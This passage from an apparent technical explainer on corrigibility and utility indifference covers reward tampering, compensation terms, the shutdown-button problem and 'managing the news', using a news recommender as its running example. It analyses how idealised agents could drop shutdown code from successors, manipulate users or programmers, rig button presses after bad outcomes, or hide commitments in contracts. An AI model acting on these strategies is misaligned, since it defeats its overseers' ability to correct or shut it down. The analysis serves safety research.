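Everitt and colleagues assume *modification-independence*, meaning that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about the world depend on the rewriting itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) splits this assumption into three parts and describes how they can fail.

- The reward function is private, so it has no direct effect on the world. This fails if others can read it, because the agent may then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A publisher might, for example, license its articles only to recommenders whose code shows that they maximise clicks.
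- The reward function carries no information about what will happen next. This fails if the agent can learn something useful by changing its function and watching how its users react.
- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on future versions of the reward function.

The third part is a problem for compensation. In the corrective reward described earlier, C = V*(R) − V(R′), the last term is what the agent expects to earn under the new reward with its own policy. A rewrite changes that policy, which changes the correction. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to a compensated agent, even one that forecasts its rewrites perfectly.

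The theorem also requires the agent to be a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents whose choices can each fall short of the best one by up to ε. In the worst case, the value lost after t steps of possible rewriting is

min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 at step 23, and all 10 available points by step 67. It grows because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of 10 that is 66 steps ahead counts as slightly less than 0.01 today, so an agent with this tolerance may accept it.

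Mistaken goals or beliefs do not compound in this way. If the agent maximises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.2, however long it runs. With an error of the same size in its beliefs, it can lose about 1.65. These are worst cases with no human correction, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. But their result weakens any guarantee that depends on an agent rejecting successors that are only slightly worse.

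An agent can also lose a safeguard without modifying itself, by manipulating people. Demski includes this possibility in *Understanding Trust*, which studies the properties that agents preserve over time. A neutral recommender might persuade its engineers to remove its neutrality.

### The filter argument

Armstrong's 2010 report has its own argument that a compensated agent would remain indifferent. It treats the rescaling of utilities as a filter F, which turns the original utility function u into v = F(u). Applying the filter a second time changes nothing:

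F(v) = v.

In the recommender example, the filter made the worlds that follow a campaign worth 5 whether or not the reader's taste narrowed. Applying the filter again would add −5 + 5 = 0, which changes nothing. Any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to whether the event in question happens.

Armstrong expects an agent with a filtered utility function to replace it only with another filtered one, unless something in the world penalises filtered agents, such as another agent that has sworn to blow them up. But he warns that this is "not automatically true". The equation describes the function v and doesn't mention successors. The agent judges a potential successor by how much v it will bring about, and an unfiltered successor might bring about just as much.

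Even a filtered successor could be dangerous. The filter applies only in worlds where the event X is decided, and Armstrong points out that an agent could raise the utility of defecting in all the others. Suppose a recommender's filter applies only when a yearly survey records whether a reader's taste has narrowed. The recommender could leave the filter intact and write a successor that gets a large reward for influencing readers who never take the survey.

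Armstrong suggests coding the filter centrally, where it would be easy to verify. People could then check that v has the same average on both sides of the event, for every group of worlds they can tell apart. That test would detect a broken filter but not a new incentive outside its range.

### When does the agent calculate its compensation?

Compensation has to match what is achievable, and this changes as the agent acts and learns. Arbital's entry on utility indifference attributes the resulting dilemma to Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Let U_X be the utility function for the time before a button is pressed and U_Y the one for afterwards. When the button is pressed, the agent receives U_Y plus an offset:

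θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y].

The agent can either recalculate θ as it goes along or have a utility function that already includes all future recalculations, and each choice causes a different failure.

Suppose the recommender recalculates θ. For example, say it expects 6 from a reader with varied taste and 10 from one with narrow taste. It sets θ = 6 − 10 = −4 and adds this to the value of narrow taste, so both are worth 6. Next month it will learn how many varied articles publishers have supplied. Varied taste will then be worth 9 if the supply is good or 3 if it is bad, with equal probability. The later recommender will set θ to −1 in the first case and −7 in the second, so it will be indifferent to the reader's taste in both.

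But the present recommender evaluates next month with θ = −4, so it always values narrow taste at 6. It would therefore prefer the reader's taste to stay varied if the supply is good, since 9 is more than 6, and to narrow if the supply is bad, since 6 is more than 3. A neutral successor that never campaigns is worth (9 + 3)/2 = 6. A successor that campaigns only when the supply is bad is worth (9 + 5)/2 = 7, because the campaign reliably narrows taste but reduces the value by 1. So the recommender would prefer a successor that isn't neutral, even though it has no reason to influence anyone today.

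Arbital describes this as an agent that doesn't approve of later versions of itself. Two expected utility maximisers with the same beliefs always make the same choices if one's utility function is a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant that is the same for every outcome still possible. Changing θ from −4 to −1 adds 3 to the outcomes with narrow taste and nothing to the others, so the two versions of the recommender rank some plans differently.

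If the utility function includes the recalculations from the start, the earlier and later versions agree, but the negative sign in front of U_Y cancels any loss in the pressed branch. Suppose the recommender considers a successor without the code for serving readers with narrow taste. The highest utility it can expect from such readers falls from 10 to 1, and θ rises from −4 to +5. The total is 6 either way, so the recommender leaves out the code if doing so saves anything at all. Arbital concludes that a self-modifying AI of this kind would not keep its shutdown function, because any disaster in worlds where the button is pressed comes with an equal bonus.

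This arithmetic doesn't depend on a button, so it also applies to preferences. The practical result may be milder, though, because code that tracks readers' tastes may be useful every day, whereas a shutdown routine does nothing useful until somebody presses the button. A recommender might keep the tracking code for the reward it brings before preferences change.

The moment at which compensation is calculated can cause other problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple form of compensation for systems that learn a person's goals. A system that shuts down receives the value it would have expected from carrying on, calculated once it has reached the state where the shutdown button is. This doesn't make up for any value the system lost by entering that state. If another route is better, the system may avoid the button or turn itself into an agent that doesn't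 have one. The paper suggests giving the system the value it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown. Similarly, a recommender that loses clicks by surveying its readers would have a motive to drop the survey if its compensation covered only the survey's result.

### Fixed and renewed reference courses

The same conflict between earlier and later versions can arise when the agent uses a reference course instead of a compensation term. It doesn't arise if every version maximises the same function of complete histories, each of which covers everything that happens from beginning to end. The policy counterfactual described earlier works this way, because Armstrong and O'Rourke define its event for every complete history, independently of the policy the agent actually follows. A recommender with this objective would approve of keeping it, even though the recommender may end up serving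 a taste the reader no longer has.

Renewing the reference course avoids serving an outdated taste, but it isn't obvious how this affects whether the agent would approve of its own objective. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) considered a similar question about *impact penalties*, which lower an agent's reward when it changes the world too much compared with some baseline. One common baseline resets at every step to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the previous step. Armstrong found that this reset alone does not create a conflict between the agent and its later self. Such a penalty depends only on the previous and present states, so every version of the agent calculates it in the same way, as it would an ordinary reward. The conflict appears when the penalty depends on the best that the agent could do from a given state, because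 the agent can then lower its penalty by removing some of its own options.

Armstrong adds that this distinction depends partly on how the situation is described. An agent that "can't go south" and an agent in a state where going south has no effect are in almost the same position, but only the first counts as having restricted its own actions. Calling a penalty an ordinary reward therefore does not guarantee that the agent will leave its successor's options unchanged.

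For reference courses, the answer depends on which course the present agent uses to judge later steps. The answers below are inferences from the definitions, not published theorems. They use the earlier figures: a varied selection of articles earns 6 from a reader with varied taste and 2 from one with narrow taste, while a narrow selection earns 3 from the reader with varied taste and 10 from the one with narrow taste.

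Suppose each version of the agent judges the whole future by the reference course that starts when it decides, as Farquhar and colleagues propose. In Monday's reference course, the reader's taste stays varied. The articles that the recommender normally shows actually have a 50% chance of narrowing it by Tuesday. A successor that renews the reference course on Tuesday will show the narrow selection if the taste has narrowed. Monday's objective gives that selection only 3, because it scores it as if the reader still had varied taste, so this successor is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. A successor that keeps Monday's reference course always shows the varied selection and scores 6.

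So the earlier agent would want its later self to keep the old reference course, and would give up as much as 1.5 to ensure this. If the later self did keep it, a reader whose taste had narrowed would see the varied selection, which earns 2 instead of 10. The agent could gain the same 1.5 by preventing the reader's taste from narrowing, since its successor would then have no new taste to respond to. But it would no longer be neutral, because it would be protecting a taste.

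The same structure appears in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents that judge each plan by their current reward function. In a small simulated world, the agent's reward function mistakenly rewards it for collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and a visit to the user would correct the mistake. An agent that accounts for how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always act on its current reward function does not avoid the user, so the user corrects the function and the agent collects diamonds.

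*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about agents whose discounting of the future changes over time. Such an agent could rewrite its utility function so that its later self discounts each period as its present self wants. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show that an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent can also follow a rational policy without this rewrite.

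The disagreement over Tuesday's articles arises only if the recommender uses the reader's real taste to predict what its successor will do. It could instead use the path-specific model for this prediction too. In that model, the successor sees a reader whose taste has followed Monday's reference course, so it shows the varied selection and scores 6. The recommender then approves of a successor that renews the reference course, but only because the model leaves out the cases in which the two disagree. The recommender also has no preference about what the successor does in those cases.

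A designer might try to remove the disagreement by making every version use Tuesday's reference course for Tuesday's reward. All versions would then maximise the same function, so the agent would approve of its objective, but that objective would no longer be neutral about influencing the reader. If Monday's campaign narrows the reader's taste, Tuesday's reference course starts from the narrow taste and assigns the reader a value of 10. The campaign is then worth 8.6 again, as it was for the ordinary recommender.

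*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* reports a related failure, in which an agent can completely undermine its impact penalty by creating a subagent if the penalty's baseline resets at every step. Creating a subagent makes no difference when the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted and the penalty doesn't refer to the agent itself.

The causal counterfactual does better than either kind of reference course. Its reward comes only from shielded readers and is a fixed function of complete histories, but it still reflects changes in taste that the recommender didn't cause. It also doesn't subtract the value of serving readers with narrow taste, so the recommender still has a reason to serve them well. But the designer has to make sure that no successor ever learns which readers are shielded.

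### Approving of one successor without rejecting others

An agent will approve of its neutral objective if four conditions hold. The objective must be a fixed function of complete histories, and neither the objective nor the rest of the world may depend on the agent's code except through its actions. The agent must correctly predict what its successors will do and judge them by its present objective. It must choose well enough that small errors do not build up. Under these conditions, a theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that the agent can't expect to do better by adopting another objective.

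A design that breaks the first condition may not last. Armstrong has proposed agents that aren't quite expected utility maximisers, and in *Consistent Plato* (2015) he wonders whether they would be stable and what they would become if they improved themselves. The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presents the claim in its title as a theorem. If the theorem is right, an agent that chooses by consequences but renews its objective inconsistently can't be reflectively stable.

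But the four conditions do not make an agent reject everything else. Under the theorem, each new policy will do as well by the original objective, and many policies may do equally well. The recommender with Armstrong's filter values a neutral copy of itself at 6. It values an ordinary click-maximiser that runs the campaign at 0.9 × (9 − 4) + 0.1 × 5 = 5, so it rejects that successor, but only because running the campaign subtracts 1. If the campaign subtracted nothing, the filter would still cancel the gain from narrowing the reader's taste, and the click-maximiser would be worth 0.9 × (10 − 4) + 0.1 × 6 = 6, the same as the neutral copy.

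The recommender would then be reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. If the click-maximiser's code also ran slightly faster, saving 0.01, the recommender would build the click-maximiser. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge a similar weakness in their corrective reward, which an agent could delete without changing its expected reward. According to *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, early research failed to find a utility function that was both reflectively stable and indifferent to shutdown.

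## Why will an indifferent agent pay nothing to keep its safeguards?

Compensation makes an agent indifferent both to whether somebody presses its shutdown button and to how it will behave if they do. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved that such an agent will accept any damage to its shutdown behaviour in return for any gain in its ordinary work, however small. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The button is their simplified model of correction in general, and they don't propose fitting one to a real machine.

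### The three-step model

The agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. The agent then takes a second action, a₂. It knows how likely a press is after each possible first action.

The programmers have two utility functions to combine. U_N covers normal operation and is a first attempt at describing their goals, so it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues want the combined function, U, to meet five requirements:

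1. After a press, the agent has a reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no reason to cause a press.
4. The agent has a reason to build successors and subagents (agents that work alongside their maker) only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximises U_N.

Switching the agent from U_N to U_S after a press would give it a reason to prevent or cause the press, unless it expected to do equally well under both. If it has a reason to cause a press but can't reach the button, it may do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it. Making the two expected values equal at the start doesn't solve the problem for long. If the agent then wins the lottery, for example, it expects more from carrying on and again has a reason to prevent a press.

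Soares and colleagues therefore use a variation on Armstrong's method, with an adjustment f that depends on what the agent has done:

- U = U_N, if nobody presses the button;
- U = U_S + f(a₁), if somebody does.

The adjustment is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

After a press, the agent does whatever is best according to U_S. U also contains f, but f is the same for every possible second action, so it doesn't change which one is best. This result is the paper's Theorem 3, and it meets the first requirement. It also means the definition isn't circular, because its last term depends on what the agent will do after a press, and that can be worked out without knowing f.

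Theorem 4 is about the agent's first action, a₁. Its short proof works out what the agent expects in each case for any choice of a₁.

- Without a press, it expects E[U_N | no press; a₁].
- With a press, it expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁). Substituting the definition of f cancels the two U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The two amounts are equal, so the probability of a press doesn't affect the total. The agent ranks its first actions only by how much normal utility they would bring if nobody pressed the button, and it won't give up any of that utility to make a press more or less likely.

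It follows, as Theorem 5, that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent continues to act like an ordinary U_N maximiser. That meets the fifth requirement, at least on the face of it. (Acting on this false certainty also gives the agent a reason to arrange for a press when a coin toss goes badly, which is the separate problem of managing the news.)

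### A gain of 0.01 and a loss of 1,000

The requirement about successors fails completely. Suppose the agent writing its successor can save a little computing time by leaving out the shutdown code. Omitting the code gains 0.01 under normal operation and loses 1,000 if somebody presses the button.

| | Keep the code | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| U_N without a press | 100 | 100.01 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
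| Adjustment f | 100 | 1,100.01 |
| Total after a press | 100 | 100.01 |

Leaving out the code raises the adjustment by 1,000.01. Of this, 1,000 compensates the agent for the ruined shutdown, and the remaining 0.01 matches the gain under normal operation. The agent is therefore 0.01 better off whether or not there is a press, so it leaves out the code. More generally, Theorem 6 shows that if one action is better than another by any amount under normal operation, the agent prefers it, however much worse it is after a press.

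If f had stayed fixed at 100, leaving out the code would have been worth 100.01 without a press and −900 with one. The agent would have kept the code unless the chance of a press was below about 1 in 100,000. But a fixed adjustment can't keep the agent indifferent to the button after a lottery win. To do that, f has to respond to the agent's own actions, and it then makes up for any damage those actions do. Arbital describes this cancellation.

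In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent is starting a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely after someone presses the shutdown button. Even if U_S severely penalizes machines that keep running, the agent won't spend any time or computing power on making them stop.

Whether the agent keeps a safeguard depends on whether it happens to help or hinder normal work, and a designer may not know which. For example, the agent would include an emergency stop if it also prevented accidents that would delay the building. The simpler compensation in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described earlier, is just as sensitive. A slight benefit from avoiding the button, such as freeing the button's hardware for another use, is enough to make the agent avoid it. In that case, if the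 agent's reward function may contain an error, no instructions from the person can prevent an expected loss.

Exact ties are no better, because the agent's choice is then undefined. The person could break ties, but an agent whose compensation keeps it exactly indifferent would face one every time it could affect its own shutdown. It would have to ask for instructions so often that there would be little point in letting it act on its own.

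*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the same gap using a model that separates the agent's decision to obey from whether the system and its subagents actually stop. The two can differ because the agent may already have built something it can't stop. The paper proves that a compensated agent will obey the shutdown instructions it receives under several assumptions, including that obedience is still possible after any first action that is best when no instruction comes. The agent in the construction example doesn't ensure this, so somebody else would have to.

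### Why a better adjustment would not help

Soares and colleagues conclude that the failure doesn't come from a poor choice of f. A U_N maximiser takes an extra 0.01 of U_N however low U_S is as a result. An agent that must behave exactly like one until somebody presses the button must take the 0.01 too. Requiring the agent to build only obedient successors therefore conflicts with requiring it to maximise U_N before the button is pressed, whenever obedience would lower U_N.

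The obvious response is to relax the requirement that the agent maximise U_N and let it sacrifice some normal utility to keep its safeguards, but then we have to decide how much. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent shouldn't preserve them "at all costs", because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Setting any limit requires a rate of exchange between normal utility and shutdown utility, which compensation had seemed to make unnecessary.

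Another response is to make the utility function penalize building agents without shutdown buttons. Soares and colleagues argue against such penalties because an agent with a motive to get round one will search for actions that have the same effect but fall outside the penalty's definition. They would rather not run that search, even if they expected it to find nothing. In the example above, the motive is only 0.01, but that is enough because the agent has no opposing motive.

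They also state that the version of indifference in Armstrong's paper on value selection avoids this failure, though it still leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs and so to take bad gambles. They don't explain how, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's own account. He accepts that his agent will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now. If the shutdown code matters only under the later values, the agent could sacrifice the code too.

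*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the stronger claim that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises total discounted reward meet all five requirements in every world of a certain class. However, the worlds in that class include an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. An agent that counts whatever rewards its future function will give has a reason to take that action, but an agent that judges it by its present function has no obvious reason to. The result therefore doesn't establish that the requirements conflict for every kind of agent. The argument of Soares and colleagues is less restricted, because it needs only a safeguard that makes the agent do worse by its own goals.

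Later designs often deal with successors separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that its method meets the other four requirements but needs an extension for this one. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) splits the requirement into two parts, one about subagents and one about successors, and claims to meet both under certain conditions. Other work leaves construction out of the model. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), for example, the agent can press the button, leave it alone or prevent a press, but it can't build anything.

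### Can the agent delete its corrective reward?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward has the same weakness. With the correction C = V*(R) − V(R′), the agent expects exactly V*(R) before its reward switches from R to R′. They say that C "isn't stable", because the agent could delete it and lose nothing.

Whether this is true depends on when the deletion takes effect and how the agent judges it. In the concert robot example, R is the reward for assigning wristbands at the door and R′ is the reward for serving drinks at the bar. If the robot deletes C after moving to the bar, nothing changes, because it has already received the correction and would maximise R′ anyway. If it deletes C at the door and starts maximising R′ immediately, it will give everyone a wristband, which raises its expected penalty at the door from 1/300 to 1/200 per person. By its original objective this is a loss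 of 1/600 per person, so the robot has a small reason not to delete C at the door.

If the robot instead counted the reward it would actually receive after the deletion, like the hedonistic agent described earlier, it would have a reason to delete C, because C is about −1/2 per person when the robot assigns wristbands honestly. The remark is therefore correct as long as the agent judges the deletion by its present objective and the deletion doesn't change how it behaves before the switch.

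But under the same assumptions, the agent also loses nothing by giving up R′. Suppose the robot's successor at the bar refused to serve anybody. V(R′) would fall from 1/2 to 0, C would rise by 1/2, and the total would stay the same. Losing R′ matters more than losing C, because C has no further use once the robot has moved to the bar, while R′ is supposed to guide everything it does there. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent will act optimally for R′ after the switch, but the theorem applies only to an agent that is still choosing its own actions at that point, not to a successor that the agent has already committed to something else.

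Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a small change. For some small ε above zero, let

C = V*(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R′).

They expect this to make C more stable while the agent probably still behaves as their theorem describes. The arithmetic in their proof shows what the change adds. Before the switch, the agent now expects

V(R′) + V*(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R′) = V*(R) + ε × V(R′).

So the agent gets a stake in its later behaviour. With ε = 0.001, a successor that loses 1,000 under R′ lowers the agent's total by 1, far more than the 0.01 it would save. But the stake protects the agent's pursuit of R′ and not C itself, because the total stays the same if the agent deletes C without changing its behaviour.

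The stake also gives the agent a reason to prepare for R′ at the expense of R, which is what C was supposed to prevent. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, it loses 1/600 at the door but raises its expected reward at the bar from 1/2 to 199/200. The extra 99/200 now counts, multiplied by ε. The robot will go back to giving everyone a wristband if

ε × 99/200 > 1/600, which means ε > 1/297.

The robot stays honest with ε = 0.001 but not with ε = 0.01. To choose a safe value, a designer would have to know how much the robot could gain from rigging, and compensation was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

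The problem extends beyond wristbands. If ε is so small that the agent always does what is best under R, its stake in R′ can only break ties. The agent will then keep a safeguard if doing so loses nothing under R, which is an improvement, but it still won't sacrifice any R to keep one. If ε is large enough that the agent will sometimes make that sacrifice for the sake of R′, the theorem no longer holds. The conflict that Soares and colleagues found between safeguards and ordinary maximising remains, and the designer now has to settle it by choosing ε.

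The agent's estimates are another weak point. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* defines the correction using the agent's own valuation of the rewards it expects, so changing how the agent makes its estimates can change what it receives. *Example of double indifference* describes an agent that damages the module that calculates its expectations. It makes worse decisions as a result, but the compensation more than makes up for them. Such an agent not only fails to protect its safeguards but also has a reason to break part of itself. The proposed remedy is a further layer of compensation.

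### From the button to people's preferences

These results are about buttons and changes of reward, so applying them to influence means choosing carefully which event the compensation covers. In an example from Carey and Everitt, a person is equally likely to want a system shut down or not, and will honestly say which unless the system manipulates them. The system gets more of its ordinary reward if it does. A compensated system manipulates the person and then obeys whatever instruction it receives, although the person may now fail to ask for a shutdown that they want. On average, this harms the person more than shutting down would have. The compensation covered the instruction but not the state of mind that produced it. For an agent to be neutral about influence, the compensation has to cover the change in people's preferences.

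With that substitution, the proof of Theorem 4 carries over, because it needs only an event, such as a button press, that may or may not happen after each action, and an agent that correctly calculates what it expects in both cases. For the recommender, let the event be that a reader's taste narrows, let U_N be the value of serving the reader if it doesn't narrow, and let U_S be the value if it does. A recommender with this kind of compensation will not give up even 0.01 of U_N to control how its successor treats readers whose tastes have narrowed.

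The successor might serve those readers badly, and it might also stop being neutral towards them. For example, it might leave readers alone while their taste is varied but, once a reader's taste has narrowed, try to narrow it to a single topic. The recommender values this successor exactly as much as one that is neutral towards everybody, so it prefers this one if it is slightly cheaper to run. The designer could write neutrality about further changes into U_S, but the recommender gives U_S no weight before the first change, so it would give up nothing to keep that part either.

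This is worse than the shutdown case in one respect. The shutdown button is supposed to be pressed rarely, and a system that obeys it soon stops acting. But readers' preferences change all the time and the recommender keeps working afterwards, so its successor could spend most of its time serving readers whom the original objective no longer protects.

The result might not carry over fully, because code for serving changed tastes, unlike a shutdown routine, may be useful every day. Some readers, for example, already have narrow taste when they arrive. If the recommender also has to be neutral towards these new arrivals, a successor that campaigned only among readers whose taste had changed would need extra code to tell the two groups apart. The agent might then stay neutral, but only because the fully neutral successor happened to need less code.

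Gradual change is also a problem, because the model requires a definite line between "pressed" and "not pressed". If the slightest shift in taste counts as a change, almost every reader will soon have changed, and the agent will be judging its actions by the rare case in which a reader has not changed. If only large shifts count, U_N still governs how the successor treats readers whose taste has shifted a little. The designer's threshold therefore determines how much of the successor's behaviour is unconstrained.

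The result also depends on how the designer made the agent neutral. A path-specific objective doesn't subtract the value of serving changed preferences, and its reference course can include such changes. Suppose the reference course includes a 20% chance that a reader's taste will narrow, and that the code for serving such readers raises the value of serving one from 1 to 10. A recommender with this objective would give up as much as 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 in value to keep the code, whereas the compensated recommender would give up nothing. Similarly, Carey and Everitt find that an agent avoids building subagents it can't shut down if its objective makes it prepare for both possible instructions without counting its influence on which one it gets. They classify this method as a special case of a path-specific objective.

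But the recommender would give something up for the code only because the reference course includes readers with narrow taste. If the designer assumes that current preferences will stay fixed, readers whose taste has narrowed again get no weight.

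## What is "managing the news", and can it be removed?

An agent manages the news when it arranges for an event to coincide with bad outcomes because it evaluates its options as if the event will not happen. Compensation makes an agent evaluate its options this way. By Theorem 4, the agent values each first action at the normal utility it would expect if nobody pressed the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues found that such an agent can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck.

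### The coin and the arm

In the paper's example, the agent is about to see the result of a fair coin toss. Under the normal utility function U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing. The agent can just watch, or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If it watches, an unpressed button tells it nothing about the coin, so it expects

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so it expects

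1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 to do so. A coin flip then makes it shut itself down half the time.

The arm has no effect on the coin. The error comes from conditioning on "no press", which means counting only the cases where the button stays unpressed. This causes no error when those cases are a fair sample of all cases, but the arm removes every case of tails from the sample.

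The extra 5 comes from the compensation term. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 under the shutdown utility function U_S. After a press, the agent receives whatever it would have expected without one, which is 10 with the arm in place.

| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 + 10 in compensation |
| Average | 5 | 10 |

Theorem 4 doesn't rule this out. It implies that the agent won't give up any normal utility to make a press more likely, but the arm changes which outcomes go together with a press. This raises the number that the agent uses to compare its actions, so by that measure the arm isn't a sacrifice.

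The good outcome can be as unlikely as you like. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed payoff of 9 or enter a lottery that yields 10 once in a million draws. The lottery alone is worth 0.00001, but with an arm that presses the button after every losing draw, it is worth 10. The agent would therefore choose the lottery with the arm and get itself shut down 999,999 times in a million.

An agent that can't reach its button can commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that the programmers will press the button. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post that reprints material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an AI that terrifies its user after each setback. The AI in effect believes that nobody can press the button, so it treats anything that would lead to a press as impossible.

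### When good news triggers the button

The incentive also works in reverse. Suppose an arm is already set to press the button when the coin lands heads. The button then stays unpressed only after tails, so the agent expects 0. It would expect 5 without the arm, so it removes the arm.

This case may be the more worrying one. A very high score may mean the agent has found a mistake in U_N, so programmers who notice such a score have good reason to press the button. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that foresaw this would have an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer pressed the button in response to high scores.

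### Is this a mistake in decision theory?

Soares and colleagues compare the behaviour to what evidential decision theory recommends, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis criticised the theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". For example, people who visit a doctor are ill more often than people who don't. Someone who followed the theory naively might stay at home because staying at home is a sign of good health. Lewis's alternative ranks actions by what they cause.

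The comparison is helpful but incomplete. An evidential agent with an ordinary utility function would not build the arm, because building it is not evidence about the coin. A causal agent with the compensated utility function would build it, because the compensation after tails really is 10. So changing the agent's decision theory would not be enough. A designer has to change the conditioning inside the objective, in the formula for the compensation. Soares and colleagues thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might work here but left the details for later.

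### Changing readers when results are poor

In the recommender example, the event is the narrowing of a reader's taste. Suppose a reader with varied taste is worth 10 in a month when advertising sells well and 2 in a bad month. The two kinds of month are equally likely, so the reader is worth 6 on average. To keep the numbers simple, assume the campaign always works.

A recommender that leaves the reader alone expects a reward of 6. If it plans to run the campaign only in bad months, taste will stay varied only in good months, so it expects 10. The campaign lowers the reward by 1, but only in months when taste narrows, and compensation covers that loss. Even if the campaign works only 90% of the time, the recommender expects about 9.2.

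So the recommender arranges for readers' preferences to change exactly when its results are poor. It may also prevent changes. If readers' taste tended to narrow on its own in good months, taste would stay varied only in bad months, and the recommender's expected result would be 2. It could raise this to 6 by keeping taste varied all year.

These calculations carry over from the button for the same reason that Theorem 4 does. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* supports reading the button this way. It reports that MIRI's researchers wish they had called the shutdown problem something like the "preference-learning problem", because it was really about an AI that takes one more yes-or-no fact about people into its preferences. The recommender doesn't have to build an arm, because its ordinary recommendations already change readers.

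### Why the agent would want to commit itself

Whether the recommender carries out its plan depends on when it calculates the compensation. If it keeps the amount it calculated at the start, in a bad month a reader is worth 2 with varied taste and 10 with narrow taste, so it runs the campaign.

If the agent recalculates after learning that the month is bad, it expects 2 from leaving the reader alone and 1 from the campaign. It would then drop the plan, which was attractive only before anyone knew what kind of month it would be.

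The recommender's earlier version therefore has a reason to take the decision away from the later one. For example, it could write a successor with a fixed rule to run the campaign whenever advertising revenue falls below some level. It values this successor at 10 and a neutral one at 6, so it would give up almost 4 to install the rule. The agent in the previous section merely failed to protect its successor's neutrality, but this one would give up something to remove that neutrality.

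The rule doesn't have to be in the successor's code. The recommender could sign a contract under which a marketing firm automatically starts the campaign if revenue falls. The contract would stay in force even if the successor were neutral, and an engineer who inspected only the successor's objective would find nothing wrong.

### Giving both cases a fixed weight

Arbital describes several attempts to remove the incentive. The simplest drops compensation and gives the two utility functions fixed weights, such as

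0.75 × E[U_N | a, no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | a, press].

An agent with this objective acts as if the probability of a press were always 25%. It has no reason to make a press more or less likely, because the weights stay the same whatever it does.

Another advantage of the fixed weights over compensation is that damage to the agent's shutdown behaviour lowers the total, because the formula doesn't subtract U_S. In the earlier example, leaving out the shutdown code would now lower the total by about 250, so the agent keeps the code.

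But the formula still conditions on whether somebody presses the button, so the agent can choose which outcomes go with a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. In its calculation, the impact happens only in the cases with a press, which have a weight of 25%. The agent acts as if it had reduced the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and treat the ticket as having a 75% chance of winning. Benja Fallenstein, one of Soares's co-authors, called such devices "infinite improbability drives" because the agent uses the button as if it could make unlikely things happen.

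A comment on the forum post *Double indifference is better indifference* describes a case that doesn't need a disaster. An agent makes paperclips by default and staples if the button is pressed, and both goals have a weight of one half. It receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, with each number equally likely, and can then press the button. Suppose that each unit makes one object. If the agent ignores its resources when it decides whether to press, it expects 5.5 objects under either goal. But it can do better by making staples whenever it has 9 units or fewer and paperclips only when it has 10. The paperclip cases then average 10 and the staple cases average 5, for a total of

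½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5.

The agent has put its single best result in a separate category, where that result counts for half of the total, but it hasn't produced anything extra. A party can gain seats in a similar way by redrawing electoral districts.

A recommender with fixed weights would do the same with its readers. It would sort good and bad months by whether the readers' taste had narrowed, and it would have to influence them to do so.

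### Looking for a stable action

The weight of 25% is arbitrary and usually false. Arbital reports a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor that would replace it with the true probability. The agent looks for an action a and a probability q that meet two conditions:

- if the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at q, then a is the best action;
- if the agent takes action a, the probability of a press really is q.

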